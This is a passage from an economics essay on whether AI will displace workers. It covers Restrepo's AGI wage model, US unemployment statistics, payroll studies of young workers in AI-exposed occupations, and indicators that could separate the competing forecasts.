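Restrepo's later model, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), gives a less drastic answer. He assumes that computers can do all useful work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing power keeps growing. He expects people to earn the value of the computing power they save. Suppose a bookkeeper's work for a year would take 100 units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth £300. A firm gains by hiring her at any wage below £30,000, because she frees those 100 units for other uses.

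Once computers can do all the essential work, hiring more people is like adding a few more computers. Output is then roughly the sum of what people and computers produce, and it grows because the number of computers grows. In the invented wage-bill figures, wages likewise stay at 60 while machine income rises from 40 to 540, so labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. The share heads towards zero as machine income keeps growing, even if wages stay the same.

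In this model, a bookkeeper's pay depends on how hard her work is to copy compared with everything else. Suppose that producing one person's necessities for a year takes 50 units of computing power. If copying her work for that year takes 100 units, she earns twice what she needs. Better software that halves both numbers leaves her no worse off. But if it makes only bookkeeping easier to copy, so that her work takes 10 units, she earns a fifth of what she needs, unless her skills let her move to work that is harder to copy.

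Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce goods in the old way and earn the old wage. The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and income from land combined would still rise.

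This reply does not much help people who own no land. After enclosure, a villager still knew how to keep a cow but had nowhere to graze it. Restrepo's zone would protect workers only if they had the means to set it up.

The guarantee also covers only workers as a group, so particular trades could still lose badly. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages grow along the way. If computing power is plentiful and firms lack only the know-how, they can automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and pay may drop suddenly. The largest drop comes when software can do the last task that required a particular skill, because people with that skill lose the extra pay they earned for being scarce.

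Other economists question whether computers will ever do all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks that may be very hard for computers to copy, and shows that people remain necessary if even one such essential task can't be automated. People also remain necessary if computing power eventually stops growing and an essential task takes too much of it to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on people checking what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) produce, since unchecked work can look useful while doing damage. Either kind of work could become very valuable without employing many people. For example, inspectors might be paid extremely well, but few would be needed if each could check the work of a thousand agents.

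### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Restrepo explains why Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee people a share of the essential work, even though computing power used for one job is not available for another. Suppose that people do all the nursing and computers do everything else. As computing power grows, the economy has a hundred times as much of everything except nursing. Patients can now pay so much for a nurse that it becomes worth using some computers for nursing, even though their advantage is greater elsewhere. People may go on nursing alongside the computers, but no nurse can then earn more than it costs to have a computer do the same work.

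In Restrepo's model, people might keep some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. He thinks much of today's work could be of this kind. But it would not bring rising wages, because firms would automate it if pay exceeded the cost of automation.

Some work may still be worth employing people for, but at wages too low to live on. Suppose the most any employer would pay for a man's work is $4 an hour. If he has no savings and the country has no minimum wage or benefits, he takes the job and counts as employed. If the legal minimum is $10, nobody hires him. If he has a comfortable pension, he may turn the job down. The same fall in labour demand can therefore be the basis for a forecast of either low or mass unemployment.

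Governments could also create jobs themselves. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to employ people in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs would meet real needs, but they would depend on a political choice to spend the gains this way, so full employment achieved like this would not mean that private employers still needed everyone.

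### The official figures

American unemployment is low. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for October and a range of 4.1% to 4.3% since March. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0% in November because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The monthly survey cannot reliably detect a change smaller than about 122,000, so November's job figure is weak evidence on its own.

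Economists read the jobs report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one and employers are limited by a shrinking workforce. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said firms were neither hiring nor firing. Wage growth supports Long's reading, since it should speed up when employers compete harder for fewer workers. Wages had risen by 3% over the year, which Long said was the slowest rate in more than five years, while prices rose by 3.7%. Demand for labour has probably weakened along with the supply, though these figures do not show that AI is the reason.

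The unemployment rate can also miss the kind of harm that machines did in England. It includes only people without work who are available for a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks, or who expect their employer to recall them from a layoff. It would have left out the underpaid handloom weavers and any spinner who had given up looking for work. In October about 7.1 million Americans were officially unemployed, and another 6 million wanted a job but were not looking or were not available. Counting those 6 million as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7.4%. A further 4.8 million were working part-time because they could not get full-time hours.

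### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They group occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment of these workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

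Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay has not adjusted. As the task model predicts, the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

However, a gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Imagine 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten who would have gone into software take jobs in shops or hospitals instead, the groups become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, even though everybody has a job. Such shifts may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it, because total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while every older group grew.

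Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between exposed and other occupations predates ChatGPT, the result weakens when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. The sample also over-represents large firms and leaves out any that opened or closed during the period. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, which makes the weaker hiring harder to explain by AI alone.

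In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among recent graduates, who ought to be among the first to suffer. Their unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. These findings are compatible with the payroll study if graduates who miss out on jobs exposed to AI find others. Some of those other jobs could be worse paid, which an unemployment rate does not measure.

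A wider shortfall in office jobs is harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown describe a report which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of this. Another reason for caution is that professional and business services, which include many office jobs, had gained 269,000 jobs since October 2025, according to official figures. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) blames a general slowdown, because summer hiring of teenagers had weakened even in the sectors AI affects least.

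### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for AI's effects in the mix of occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating work on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk should fall. The lab's first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

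This is good evidence against the idea that AI has already destroyed jobs across the economy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree on that point. But the mix of occupations can stay stable even when some workers lose their jobs. If a firm replaces two junior programmers with one senior one, and other firms hire programmers at the usual rate, the occupation may barely shrink. The mix also doesn't measure pay. Researchers also disagree about which occupations to watch. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, measures of what AI could do in a job and measures of how much people use it there often rank occupations differently.

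### What AI can do and what firms use it for

AI test scores have risen much faster than employment figures have changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best score on a set of software problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and that in a 2025 test AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a range of paid tasks. Both results are now old, and current systems are considerably better.

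Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, offers a more recent example. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, he described a system he had built that turned a short prompt into a 65-page economics paper in about six hours, though he judged the paper not good enough for a mid-level journal. He also estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work for which the council had employed roughly 35. If he is right, all 35 would stay busy with that work only if the council wanted about three and a half times as much of it.

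The council might want more economists. Casey Mulligan, another economist who worked there, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase the demand for economists. Furman thinks analysis and writing are easier to automate than meetings, testimony and persuasion. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, asked where senior economists would come from if junior jobs disappeared.

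A good test score shows that a system can do a task under test conditions, but not what the system costs to run, how often someone must correct it, or whether the firm can reorganise its work around it. Restrepo makes the same distinction in his model, where firms leave tasks that AI could do to people whenever computing power is worth more elsewhere. If scores are good and unemployment is low, AI may mostly be helping people do their jobs, or firms may only have been slow to use it. Employment figures for 2026 cannot show which explanation is right, and if it is the second, low unemployment in 2026 gives little reason to expect the same in 2030.

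### Signs that would separate the views

Hiring at firms that automate heavily can be a misleading guide to overall demand for workers, because these firms may take business from others. Richard Arkwright hired families while his machines took work from hand spinners elsewhere. A modern accounting firm might likewise use AI to win clients and hire ten people while its rivals dismiss thirty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn about this problem and about reverse causation, since firms that are already growing may be the ones that adopt AI. Comparing whole industries is safer because it includes the firms that lose business.

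| What to watch | If demand moves to other human tasks | If AI replaces people more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies in the industries that automate most | Firms advertise new kinds of jobs and struggle to fill them | Vacancies fall, and firms fill the rest quickly |
| Pay offered to new staff | It rises faster than prices | It stagnates or falls behind prices |
| Young people who would once have joined these industries | They find work at similar pay | They take worse-paid work or stop looking |
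| Pay for work that AI cannot yet do | It rises as employers compete for people | It falls as displaced workers crowd in |

Vacancies should be checked against pay, because AI makes job advertisements easy to write and employers may post more of them without meaning to hire. An employer who raises the wage to fill a post gives better evidence of needing someone. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues' *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses in California. A wave of layoffs should show up in these claims, but they will largely miss graduates whom nobody hired.

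Wages could rise for a long time and still collapse later, as they do in Korinek's simulation. Better evidence would come from occupations in which AI had taken over the last task that needed a person. If most of those workers soon found jobs at similar pay, and this happened in one occupation after another, there would still be plenty for people to do. If each group had to accept lower pay than the one before, well-paid work would be running out, even if unemployment were only 4%.
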